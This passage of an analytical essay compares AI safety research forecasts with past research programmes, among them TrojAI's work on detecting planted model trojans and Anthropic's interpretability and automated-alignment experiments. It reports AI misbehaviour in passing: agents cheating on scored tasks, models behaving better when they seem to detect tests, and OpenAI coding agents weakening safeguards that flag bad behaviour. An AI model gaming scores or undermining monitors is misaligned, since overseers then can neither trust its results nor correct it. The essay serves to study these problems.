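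Anthropic has put the methods to use. In April 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the safety reports the company publishes with its models, described the model as Anthropic's most capable to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of how Anthropic examined the model, reported that researchers found features they labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reported that all the company's recent system cards included evidence from interpretability.

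Using a method regularly is a much lower standard than detecting most problems with it. In February 2026 Anthropic set a more modest goal for 1 October: to include interpretability in its alignment assessments and try to learn more from it than from behaviour alone. *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company had only "moderate confidence" in achieving the interpretability parts, partly because analysing a new model might take longer than its release date allowed.

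The company had "high confidence" in the other parts of its alignment assessments. These apparently included thorough attempts to refute its own arguments that its models are safe, for example by testing its methods on deliberately misaligned models. In October it admitted that it had done this less extensively than intended. It then retired the entire goal while it considered which goals would be most useful for alignment. The update did not include a figure for the share of planted problems that interpretability finds.

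Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the tools are not yet reliable enough. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which mentions "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". That passage is about fully understanding a model, which is more than Amodei's goal requires. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. If the tools reliably caught most problems, Anthropic should have been less uncertain. The 2027 goal looks more likely to be missed than met, although up to 13 months remain.

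Anthropic did better on a narrower goal. In February 2026 it set out to build an automated system that would find weaknesses in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside experts it pays to do so. It was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. In the company's comparison, the system equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 tests on its biological weapons filters. It took one or two days, whereas the human contests had lasted weeks or months.

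Anthropic both set this goal and judged the result, as the Gates Foundation did when it graded its 44 projects. But the result is more convincing than a green label because the system and the people tried to break the same filters.

### Two completed American programmes

In February 2019 the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect trojans, which are hidden flaws that someone plants in an AI model so that it misbehaves when it meets a particular trigger. A sabotaged security system, for example, might stop almost every intruder but let through anyone whose traffic contains a certain pattern. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and added the aim of removing trojans without making the model much less accurate.

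The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), is unusually frank for a funder's account of its own programme. It describes two main ways of detecting a trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up the model. It is fast and works best on small models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger, which takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful as the models grew.

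Both methods worked in many of the programme's tests. In one test on language models, where the planted triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time, four teams scored perfectly at telling sabotaged models from clean ones. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less dependable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were no better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, less dependable triggers had made little difference.

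Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives, but also that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely and that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. Both can be true because IARPA set the programme's original goal for the AI of 2019. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in the same month that TrojAI was announced. The programme could not begin work on large language models until 2023, when Meta made a suitable one available to researchers. By the time the programme ended, leading models had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, but TrojAI had covered only models with up to about seven billion.

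TrojAI's teams could meet a target and find that the models people most wanted to protect had changed. Grand Challenges had no close equivalent to this problem. A malaria vaccine that took 15 years to develop would still be aimed at much the same disease, even though the parasites evolve.

One of TrojAI's experiments is also relevant to Amodei's goal. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and on one with a trojan that responded to the word "playfully". They hoped the trigger would activate a distinctive set of features in the model with the trojan. The features differed in several layers, but they also differed on harmless text, so the researchers could not conclude that they had found the trojan.

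A simpler method, a linear probe, often worked well when researchers trained it on labelled examples of the trojan in action. But a tool that needs examples of a known fault will not help much in finding faults nobody has thought to look for. The autoencoder experiment used one small model and one trigger, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's much larger effort.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran its Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. It is less clearly a safety programme, since its main purpose was to help soldiers and analysts know when to trust an AI system. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says the programme aimed to create techniques that would make models easier to explain while keeping them accurate. The final product was to be a software library that other developers could use.

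DARPA delivered the library on schedule. Eleven teams developed techniques, and about 12,700 people took part in studies of whether the explanations helped. The programme found evidence that training a model to explain itself can sometimes improve its performance, although its planners had expected a trade-off between explainability and performance. Another team was supposed to turn psychological theories of explanation into a computational model, but found this too difficult and produced a descriptive model instead.

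The programme was on time partly because DARPA had promised only a collection of methods. It did not have to show that users could understand any AI system they might meet, and there is still no general way to make that possible.

### Which forecasts were right?

The table shows how the main forecasts scored as of early December 2026. Some were goals rather than predictions, and a sponsor can reasonably set a goal that it expects to miss. "Too pessimistic" means progress was faster than expected, even where this was bad for safety.

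| Forecast or goal | Made | Due | Result so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | 2023 | July 2027 | Team closed in May 2024 | Cannot yet be scored |
| OpenAI: 20 percent of its computing power for the effort | 2023 | July 2027 | Team never came close to receiving it | Too optimistic about support |
| Safeguarded AI: expected pace of general AI | 2024 | No single date | Every leading model in the year to November 2025 beat the director's expectations | Too pessimistic |
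| Safeguarded AI: high-risk AI might not become openly available | 2024 | No date | ARIA says events have disproved this | Too optimistic |
| Safeguarded AI: international agreement on a gatekeeper | 2024 | Within 15 years | Director now thinks timely agreement less likely | Probably too optimistic |
| Safeguarded AI: demonstration in at least one area | 2024 | End of 2027 | Main application changed to cybersecurity | Cannot yet be scored |
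| Amodei: interpretability reliably detects most problems | 2025 | 2027 | In regular use; reliability not shown | Cannot yet be scored |
| Amodei: an "MRI for AI" | 2025 | 2030–2035 | Early progress | Cannot yet be scored |
| Anthropic: thorough testing of its safety arguments | February 2026 | October 2026 | Less extensive than intended; goal retired | Too optimistic |
| Anthropic: automated search for weaknesses in its filters | February 2026 | January 2027 | Finished in October 2026 | Slightly too pessimistic |
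| TrojAI: detect trojans | 2019 | End of programme | Worked on many smaller models, but not dependable on large language models | Partly right |
| TrojAI: remove trojans without damaging the model | 2022 | End of programme | Reduces the threat but cannot guarantee removal | Too optimistic |
| Explainable AI: a software library | By 2018 | 2021 | Delivered | About right |
| Explainable AI: a computational model of explanation | By 2017 | 2021 | Descriptive model only | Too optimistic |

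Six of the 14 forecasts were too optimistic, or probably were, and two were too pessimistic. The pessimistic ones concerned AI's abilities and a task that a computer could attempt and check within days. Three of the optimistic ones depended on what companies or governments would choose to do, which even good research could not have determined.

These counts depend on how the goals are divided, and they are not a success rate. The 14 forecasts come from only five organisations, and those from the same programme are not independent. Most of the verdicts rely on the sponsors' own accounts.

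The selection could bias the results in either direction. It leaves out programmes that never published a date and any that closed without explaining why, so it may favour organisations that were confident of their plans or willing to admit mistakes. But it may also favour failures, since Superalignment is well known largely because it collapsed.

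## Do the causes of delay apply to AI safety research?

No published study appears to have compared Grand Challenges with AI safety research, so the comparison below is inferred from the two records. Some causes of delay in the health programme barely exist in AI, while others are at least as strong. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Cause of delay | Health programme | AI safety research | How far it applies |
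|---|---|---|---|
| Slow experiments | Years of animal work and human trials | Hours for many tests, days or longer for some | Much less |
| Approval | A separate licence for each product | Companies mostly decide for themselves | Less, so far |
| Dependence on others | Manufacturers, buyers and health ministries | The few companies that build leading models | Little for those companies' own researchers, a lot for outsiders |
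| Money for late stages | Nobody would pay for efficacy trials | Safety teams can lose out on computing power | About as much |
| Value that depends on a whole system | One heat-stable vaccine did not remove the refrigerator | One company's safeguard does not cover another's model | About as much |
| Errors in choosing projects | Panels picked about 3 percent of applicants | Experts often disagree about proposals | At least as much |
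| Uncertain goal | Unknown immune responses for some diseases | Safety of systems that do not exist yet | More |

### Faster experiments

The health teams had to wait for living things to grow. Connor McMeniman spent two years injecting mosquito embryos before Scott O'Neill's dengue project could properly begin. AI researchers can retrain a small model and test it within an hour, and AI agents can now do much of this work on their own.

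The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The experiment covered ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours.

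The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A method that raised a model from 60 to 80 percent would therefore have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests for each fault with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

The agents reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.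 Five agents cost about $4 an hour each, or at most $960 for a full run, not counting the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

The contest was not quite fair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150, so the optimiser's curse inflated its score, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check for side effects would reliably have caught only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a higher score by chance.

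In a smaller experiment that was closer to real products, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early model's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent.

OpenAI has published broader figures on its own research. In October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79 percent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 percent).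 OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the agents may have improved less than the figures suggest.

Experiments on AI will not always be quick, and safety experiments could become slower as they become more important. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder faults will appear only after an agent has worked for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably.

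### Choosing what to work on

The programme's most expensive mistakes came partly from poor choices about what to fund, such as asking for heat-stable vaccines without working out what they would save. Faster experiments do not prevent such choices, and AI models do not yet seem to help much in avoiding them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of safety research proposals to see whether they could tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent for a coin toss. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

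With so few pairs, each score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the results cannot reliably rank the models. But almost every model scored close enough to 50 percent to have been guessing. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question, and too little to whether the research would be good.

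A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong fairly objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both models and people might do better with more time. Agreement with experts is also only a stand-in for being right, since nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which succeed.

The human researchers' estimated agreement was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68 percent after they discussed them and judgements they were unsure of were left out. It reached 77 percent only when Baig and colleagues also dropped the pairs with similar scores. An AI wrote all the proposals, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart. Even so, a funder who relies on quick individual ratings of safety proposals should expect large errors, and therefore a strong optimiser's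 curse.

Cheap experiments also produce more results than people can read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened. The agents also tended to misunderstand the purpose of a task when the score measured it imperfectly.

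### From paper to deployed model

A safety technique can reach users much faster than a vaccine, because a company can add it to its next model without building a factory. The table shows how long three adopted techniques took to reach users.

| Technique | Published | In use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, in OpenAI's default models for developers | 4 years 7 months |
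| Sparse autoencoders for language models | Autumn 2023 | September 2025, in the checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release | About 2 years |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, with Claude Opus 4 | Under 4 months |

In learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind first showed in 2017 that this worked on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI first applied the method to language models in September 2019, and it became standard at the company a little over two years later. Much of the delay came from the lack of a product that could use the method, since chatbots were not yet good enough to sell.

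Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content, such as help with making weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules. Simpler filters for harmful text had existed for years, so the change introduced in less than four months was an improvement on an existing idea rather than a new one.

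All three gaps are far shorter than the 17 years often quoted for medicine. But the table, like the study of 32 famous treatments, includes only successes and leaves out everything that companies ignored. Each company had also worked on the technique it adopted. Robert Sievers lacked that advantage with his inhaled measles vaccine, because the University of Colorado did not manufacture vaccines.

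Companies can also repair safeguards quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how an early version of the OpenAI model, tested with its separate classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on the test. OpenAI released the model 18 days after receiving the preliminary findings, whereas Sievers's small safety trial took three years.

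Yet an early version of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had not shown this weakness. Developers can lose a safety property when they train a new model, and then they have to notice the loss and restore the property. A measles vaccine that works in one year's children will work in the next year's, but adopting a safety technique is closer to a recurring task, because companies release new models every few months.

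Researchers outside AI companies face a problem more like the health programme's. Even if Safeguarded AI finishes its toolkit, it will still depend on others to use it. Researchers inside a company are not always better off. Managers turned down the Superalignment team's requests for computing power, for example.

Wide adoption is harder still. As with the clinic refrigerator, a single exception is enough to spoil the benefit, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without good filters. Anthropic went from paper to product in four months, but that does not add filters to a model that another company releases for anyone to download and modify. People will be protected from that kind of misuse only when the slowest important developer adopts good filters or society finds another defence.

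### A goal that nobody can test directly

Everyone agreed that O'Neill's mosquitoes would be a success if fewer people caught dengue, and researchers could count cases. Even when a disease is too rare for that, developers may have a good substitute, such as measuring antibodies that earlier research has shown to protect people.

Safety researchers have many substitutes of this kind and much less evidence connecting them to the goal. They want to know whether an AI system more capable than any today would behave well when it had the chance to do serious harm. That system does not exist yet, and once it does, testing it in the real situation may be too dangerous. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a November 2026 post by frmsaul on LessWrong, gives the question of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models as an example of a problem that is hard to turn into a task with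 a numerical score.

Tests of existing systems have limits too. In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". One reason is that models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Researchers testing ways to control dengue don't face this problem with the virus.

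The usual answer is to combine many imperfect tests. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could mislead researchers badly, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work. The results share methods and assumptions, the AIs doing the research share training data, and the people who check their work share biases. If one test misses a problem, the others are therefore more likely to miss it too.

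Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of passing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1 percent. If all three miss the same models, the chance is still 10 percent. Researchers could not tell these cases apart from each test's results alone, and could not easily measure the difference without a set of dangerous models whose faults they already knew.

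Some extrapolation does work. The improvements that Chen and colleagues found in small models held in larger ones, and in separate runs agents also reduced the ten faults in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Developers can learn which methods carry over by making predictions about each new generation of models and checking them. But this only helps if the next model is fairly similar to the last, and it gives little warning of a fault that first appears in a system able to hide it.

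The vaccine programme had one comparable difficulty, in Challenge 6, but scientists could vaccinate volunteers and wait to find out which immune responses protect people.

### Deadlines

A late vaccine is still worth having. If a vaccine patch prevented a tenth of the 107,500 or so measles deaths a year, a two-year delay would lead to about 21,500 more deaths, but the patch would still save more than 10,000 people a year once it arrived.

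A safety method may have to be ready before a particular capability is, because a method that would have controlled an AI system is useless if it arrives two years after that system causes an irreversible disaster. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that researchers might need to do it very fast. People are slow and there are few experts. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* concludes that unless the problem turns out to be easy, the world will have to automate the work or really hold back the most capable systems.

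This makes two forecasts important, whereas the health programme needed only one. Suppose a team expects to finish a method in four years and expects the dangerous capability in eight, which seems to leave four years to spare. If the work takes two years longer than planned and the capability arrives two years sooner, the team has no time to spare, although either mistake alone would have left two years.

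Recent forecasts of capability have mostly been wrong in the dangerous direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, and the general public underestimated AI by the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Some of the misses were very large:

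| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters on the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Median AI researcher on solving a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

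Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the average forecast was even less accurate. The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024.

Some forecasts slightly overestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd reckons that what company leaders predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

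This pattern fits the health programme better than it first appears to. The people most prone to overpromise were describing their own projects, as the planning fallacy predicts. Forecasters who underestimated what AI could do were fairly accurate about how slowly the economy would change in response, and that economic change is the part that resembles translation. A safety programme could easily overestimate the progress of its own research and underestimate everyone else's.

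Todd chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period, so past underestimates do not prove that current forecasts predict progress that is too slow. Forecasters have presumably adjusted, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025.

The deadline is also less rigid than a single date, because dangerous capabilities may arrive gradually, and a method that comes too late for one system could still protect people from the next. Developers can also decide to wait, whereas the Gates Foundation could not pause the spread of malaria while research continued. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules compulsory. But planning a research programme around a slowdown requires another forecast, that competitors will agree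 to it.

### Will safety research keep pace?

Optimists point out that the AI systems creating the deadline can also do the research. Carlsmith uses the term "alignment MVP" for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Once such an AI existed, the supply of research would no longer depend on a few hundred or a few thousand people, and each more capable generation could help make the next one safe. The experiment in which Sonnet 5 brought a stronger model close to the standard of Anthropic's own training is an early, limited example of this.

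Companies are also putting more effort into safety. EconoTimes reported that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase in any research area the company tracked. OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff moving from other work, and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

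Pessimists doubt that this will be enough. In *Import AI 461*, a newsletter issue headed "Alignment is not on track", Clark (2026) wrote that better alignment techniques were needed before anyone could be confident about AI improving itself. frmsaul argues that AI companies concentrate on automating capabilities research, and that safety researchers have built too few tests of their own. And in October OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

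The disagreement depends largely on how much of safety research can be measured. Agents speed up both safety and capabilities research, so safety keeps pace only if it speeds up about as much. Suppose agents make measurable work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. If 90 percent of capabilities research is measurable but only half of safety research is, capabilities research becomes about 5.3 times faster overall and safety research about 1.8 times faster, because people still have to do the other half of safety research at the old speed.

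Nobody knows the true percentages, but the direction seems right. Chen and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging so far, warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability is becoming difficult to measure too, but a developer can still tell whether a program runs or a proof is correct. The pessimists therefore have the stronger argument for now. Their case would be much weaker if models could judge research proposals as well as experts do, but the best model Baig and colleagues tested fell well short of that.

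## How should a directed AI safety programme set and report its timelines?

A directed AI safety programme should make three forecasts: when it will have a good result, when that result will hold up on the most capable models, and when developers will use it. Each should be a range of dates with probabilities. Grand Challenges published no such forecasts, and the later stages surprised Gates.

### From a result to a method in use

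Showing that a method also works on a leading model needs its own forecast, because good results on small models sometimes disappear on large ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better training methods. When Anthropic tried the most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents had worked on models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and that the gain on Sonnet 4 was half a point.

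Anthropic used only one simple evaluation, so the method may have been better than it looked. The company's later experiment on an early version of Opus 4.8 went much better. With one failure and one success as evidence, a forecaster should give this stage a wide range.

Researchers often publish before they reach this stage. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, used an AI model to score 477 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025. In 64 percent of them, researchers established the central result without any AI model or with one well behind the leaders. Only 2.7 percent needed a leading model. This is good news for researchers who have no access to leading models. However, the analysis did not check how many of the results later held up on one, which is the number a forecaster needs most and which nobody seems to have.

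The gap probably also differs between fields. About 87 percent of the interpretability papers did not use a leading model, while most work on evaluations benefited at least somewhat from more capable models. An interpretability programme should therefore allow more time for replication than a programme that tests leading models from the start.

### A worked schedule

Suppose a funder pays a team for five years to build a tool that detects hidden faults in AI models. "Adoption" means that two leading developers run the tool on every new model before release. The figures in this example are invented.

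The team has a 10 percent chance of getting a good result in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next two years and 10 percent in each of the last two, or 70 percent over the five years. A good result has a 50 percent chance of replicating on a leading model. If it replicates, there is a 60 percent chance that developers adopt it. Replication and adoption, when they succeed, are each equally likely to take one year or two, and funding for both continues after the grant ends.

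The chance of replication in year three, for example, is 7.5%. The team could get its result in year two and replicate it in one year (20% × 25% = 5%), or get it in year one and take two years to replicate it (10% × 25% = 2.5%). The table shows the running total of these chances.

| By the end of | Good result | Replicated on a leading model | Adopted by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
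| Year 2 | 30% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Year 3 | 50% | 10% | 0.75% |
| Year 4 | 60% | 20% | 3.75% |
| Year 5 | 70% | 27.5% | 9% |
| Year 7 | 70% | 35% | 18% |
| Year 9 | 70% | 35% | 21% |

By the end of the grant, the team has a 70 percent chance of a good result but only a 9 percent chance that developers are using it. Much of the gap comes from the low success rates of the later stages, which leave only a 21 percent chance (70% × 50% × 60%) that developers ever use the result. The rest comes from delay, because more than half of that 21 percent falls after year five. A programme could honestly advertise this project as 70 percent or 9 percent likely to succeed, depending on whether it defined success as a good result or as use by developers before the grant ends.

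The funder should also say how unsure it is of its assumptions. If the chance of replication could be from 30 to 70 percent and the chance of adoption from 40 to 80 percent, the forecast for adoption by year five ranges from about 4 to 17 percent.

Under this schedule, speeding up the later stages would help more than improving the chance of a good result. If each later stage took one year whenever it succeeded, adoption by year five would rise from 9 to 15 percent. Raising the chance of a good result from 70 to 85 percent would lift it only to 11 percent.

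Real forecasts should start from the record of similar projects, as reference class forecasting recommends, and should mark down the winning applicants' own estimates to allow for the optimiser's curse. AI safety has hardly any such record yet, so the first programmes to publish stage-by-stage forecasts would mostly help later ones. Making the forecasts requires little beyond staff time, and the bigger danger is that people will mistake a guess of 9 percent for a measurement.

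### Progress elsewhere

The date by which developers will need the tool depends on other people's work, so it needs its own forecast. Suppose the dangerous capability is equally likely to arrive in each of the next ten years. The chance that developers adopt the tool before the year the capability arrives is then just under 9 percent, compared with 21 percent for adoption at any time. This calculation assumes that the adoption and arrival dates are independent. Fast AI progress would probably also speed up the research, but it would not necessarily make companies adopt the tool any sooner once it is ready.

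A modest error about the speed of research can make a plan fail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than 12 months. In the main scenario, safety research has to make the final model about 57 times less dangerous, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

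Gan took the scenario's figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. A programme could help by reporting how quickly its methods improve on a fixed set of tests, though this would not measure the danger directly.

Programmes should also decide in advance what would make part of their work unnecessary or too late. Dalrymple told ARIA it had not occurred to him that he could drop the machine learning strand of Safeguarded AI so close to the application deadline. With a written rule, the question would have come up sooner.

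For the imagined tool, the funder might review the project if a general-purpose model could find 90 percent of planted faults without the tool's help. It might also plan for the team to drop the full version and offer developers a cruder one if models reach a specified level of capability before the tool's results are replicated. These rules should lead to a review rather than automatic closure, because a model can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

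In the new plan for Safeguarded AI, Ammann lists questions that the programme will keep revisiting, including whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" and whether to open another call for applications in 2027. But she doesn't name any results that would settle them.

### Bringing in the users

The heat-stable vaccine teams solved much of the problem they were given, but manufacturers and clinics had little use for the solution. The obvious remedy is to ask the eventual users to help formulate the problem, and GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) offers some evidence for it. GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, examined a random sample of ten DARPA programmes to see what helped new technology reach military users. The two most important factors were demand for the technology and a link to an area in which DARPA had a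 lasting interest, and both were generally visible at the start. The sample is small, and demand is easier to see in hindsight, but the finding fits what happened to the vaccines.

For the imagined tool, a developer could agree before the first grant to provide access to a leading model. It could also promise to try the tool by a certain date if the tool passed an agreed test and stayed within a set limit on computing power. Military research programmes already use similar contracts, called technology transition agreements, and in 2013 many officials told GAO that these helped hold both sides to their commitments. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team, by contrast, was too vague to enforce.

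If such an agreement cut both later stages to one year and raised the chance of adoption from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of adoption by year five would rise from 9 to 20 percent. But developers would also gain influence over the research. They will tend to prefer cheap safeguards that do not delay a release, and the most important safeguard may be expensive and cause a delay. A funder should therefore keep some projects independent of developers and count regulators among the users.

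An agreement also cannot make a company want to adopt safety practices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argues that developers need stronger incentives to adopt good practices. If so, a programme can do its own work well and still miss its adoption forecast because developers lack those incentives.

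### Milestones at ARPA-E

The best evidence on managing risky projects comes from ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA. It gives teams an average of $2.3 million to develop new energy technology, usually over two or three years. Programme directors meet each team at least quarterly and can change a project's milestones, extend its deadline, adjust its budget or end it.

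*ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a 2017 National Academies assessment, found that directors used these powers often but rarely to end a project. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, while only 25 of 440 ended early. Projects ran half a year longer than planned on average. Even with close supervision, directors mostly adjusted projects by giving them more time.

Every quarter, ARPA-E's directors rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it was behind but could recover, or red if it had missed a critical milestone. About a third of red projects had a better rating the next quarter. ARPA-E did not close projects automatically. Some projects recovered and ran to the end after several red quarters in a row, and a rule that closed every project after two red quarters would have stopped them.

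But a rating can also improve because the director has made the milestone easier. The National Academies could not tell how often this happened, because ARPA-E did not systematically record why it changed milestones. An AI safety programme should record the reason for each change and keep publishing the original forecast beside the current one. Otherwise a project could be rated on schedule against its revised milestones every quarter and still finish years late.

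Goldstein and Kearney, who analysed ARPA-E's data for the National Academies, later published a fuller study, *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020). They found that staff changed timelines more than anything else, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects that staff had shortened or cut produced fewer short-term research outputs than others that ended up a similar size. Staff may therefore have picked the right projects to cut, although the cuts themselves could also have disrupted the work. The study supports active management as a way to limit losses, but provides less evidence on whether it produces more successes.

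This kind of supervision requires many expert staff. ARPA-E had about 15 programme directors, all with research doctorates, for a budget of roughly $280 million a year. An AI safety funder would have to hire similar experts away from the research it wants to support. Turnover may matter less than one would expect, since 70 percent of ARPA-E's projects changed director at least once and the National Academies found no sign that this harmed them.

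### The pull towards safe, measurable work

Strict milestones suit some research better than others. The National Academies cite a 2011 paper by the economist Gustavo Manso, who distinguished between improving a known technology and exploring for a new one. Short-term rewards and strict rules for stopping a project can work well for improving a known technology. Exploration needs long horizons and tolerance of early failure, because a researcher who will lose a grant for failing has good reason to try only what will probably work.

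A funder that measured only how long mosquitoes lived, for example, would have graded Scott O'Neill's *Wolbachia* project a failure.

The temptation to favour measurable work is stronger in AI safety, where some faults are easy to score and others have no measure at all. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks could already measure, and they limit their optimism to "well-characterized failures". A programme that paid for progress on benchmarks would get plenty of work on sycophancy and very little on whether a future model could hide its intentions.

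The Gates Foundation moved in this direction after its disappointment. Mungcal reported in 2010 that it was concentrating on technologies with the biggest near-term uses. By 2014, according to HeraldNet, most new Grand Challenges grants had built-in milestones and "a decidedly practical bent". That may have been the right decision for global health, but it shows how easily a funder that has been too optimistic about ambitious research can end up funding less of it.

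One remedy is to set milestones for answering specific questions. The team building the fault detector might have a year to establish whether the detector's signals also appear in harmless models. A clear "yes" would count against the tool but still meet the milestone. But a weak team can claim to have learned something from almost any result, so someone outside the team has to judge whether the answer is clear and worth having.

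Another option is to let experts fund some proposals that reviewers dislike or disagree about. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded would have been rejected if it had chosen only the highest-scoring proposals. The National Academies found no evidence that these projects did worse than the others, though too few had finished for a proper statistical test.

### Evaluation before the first grant

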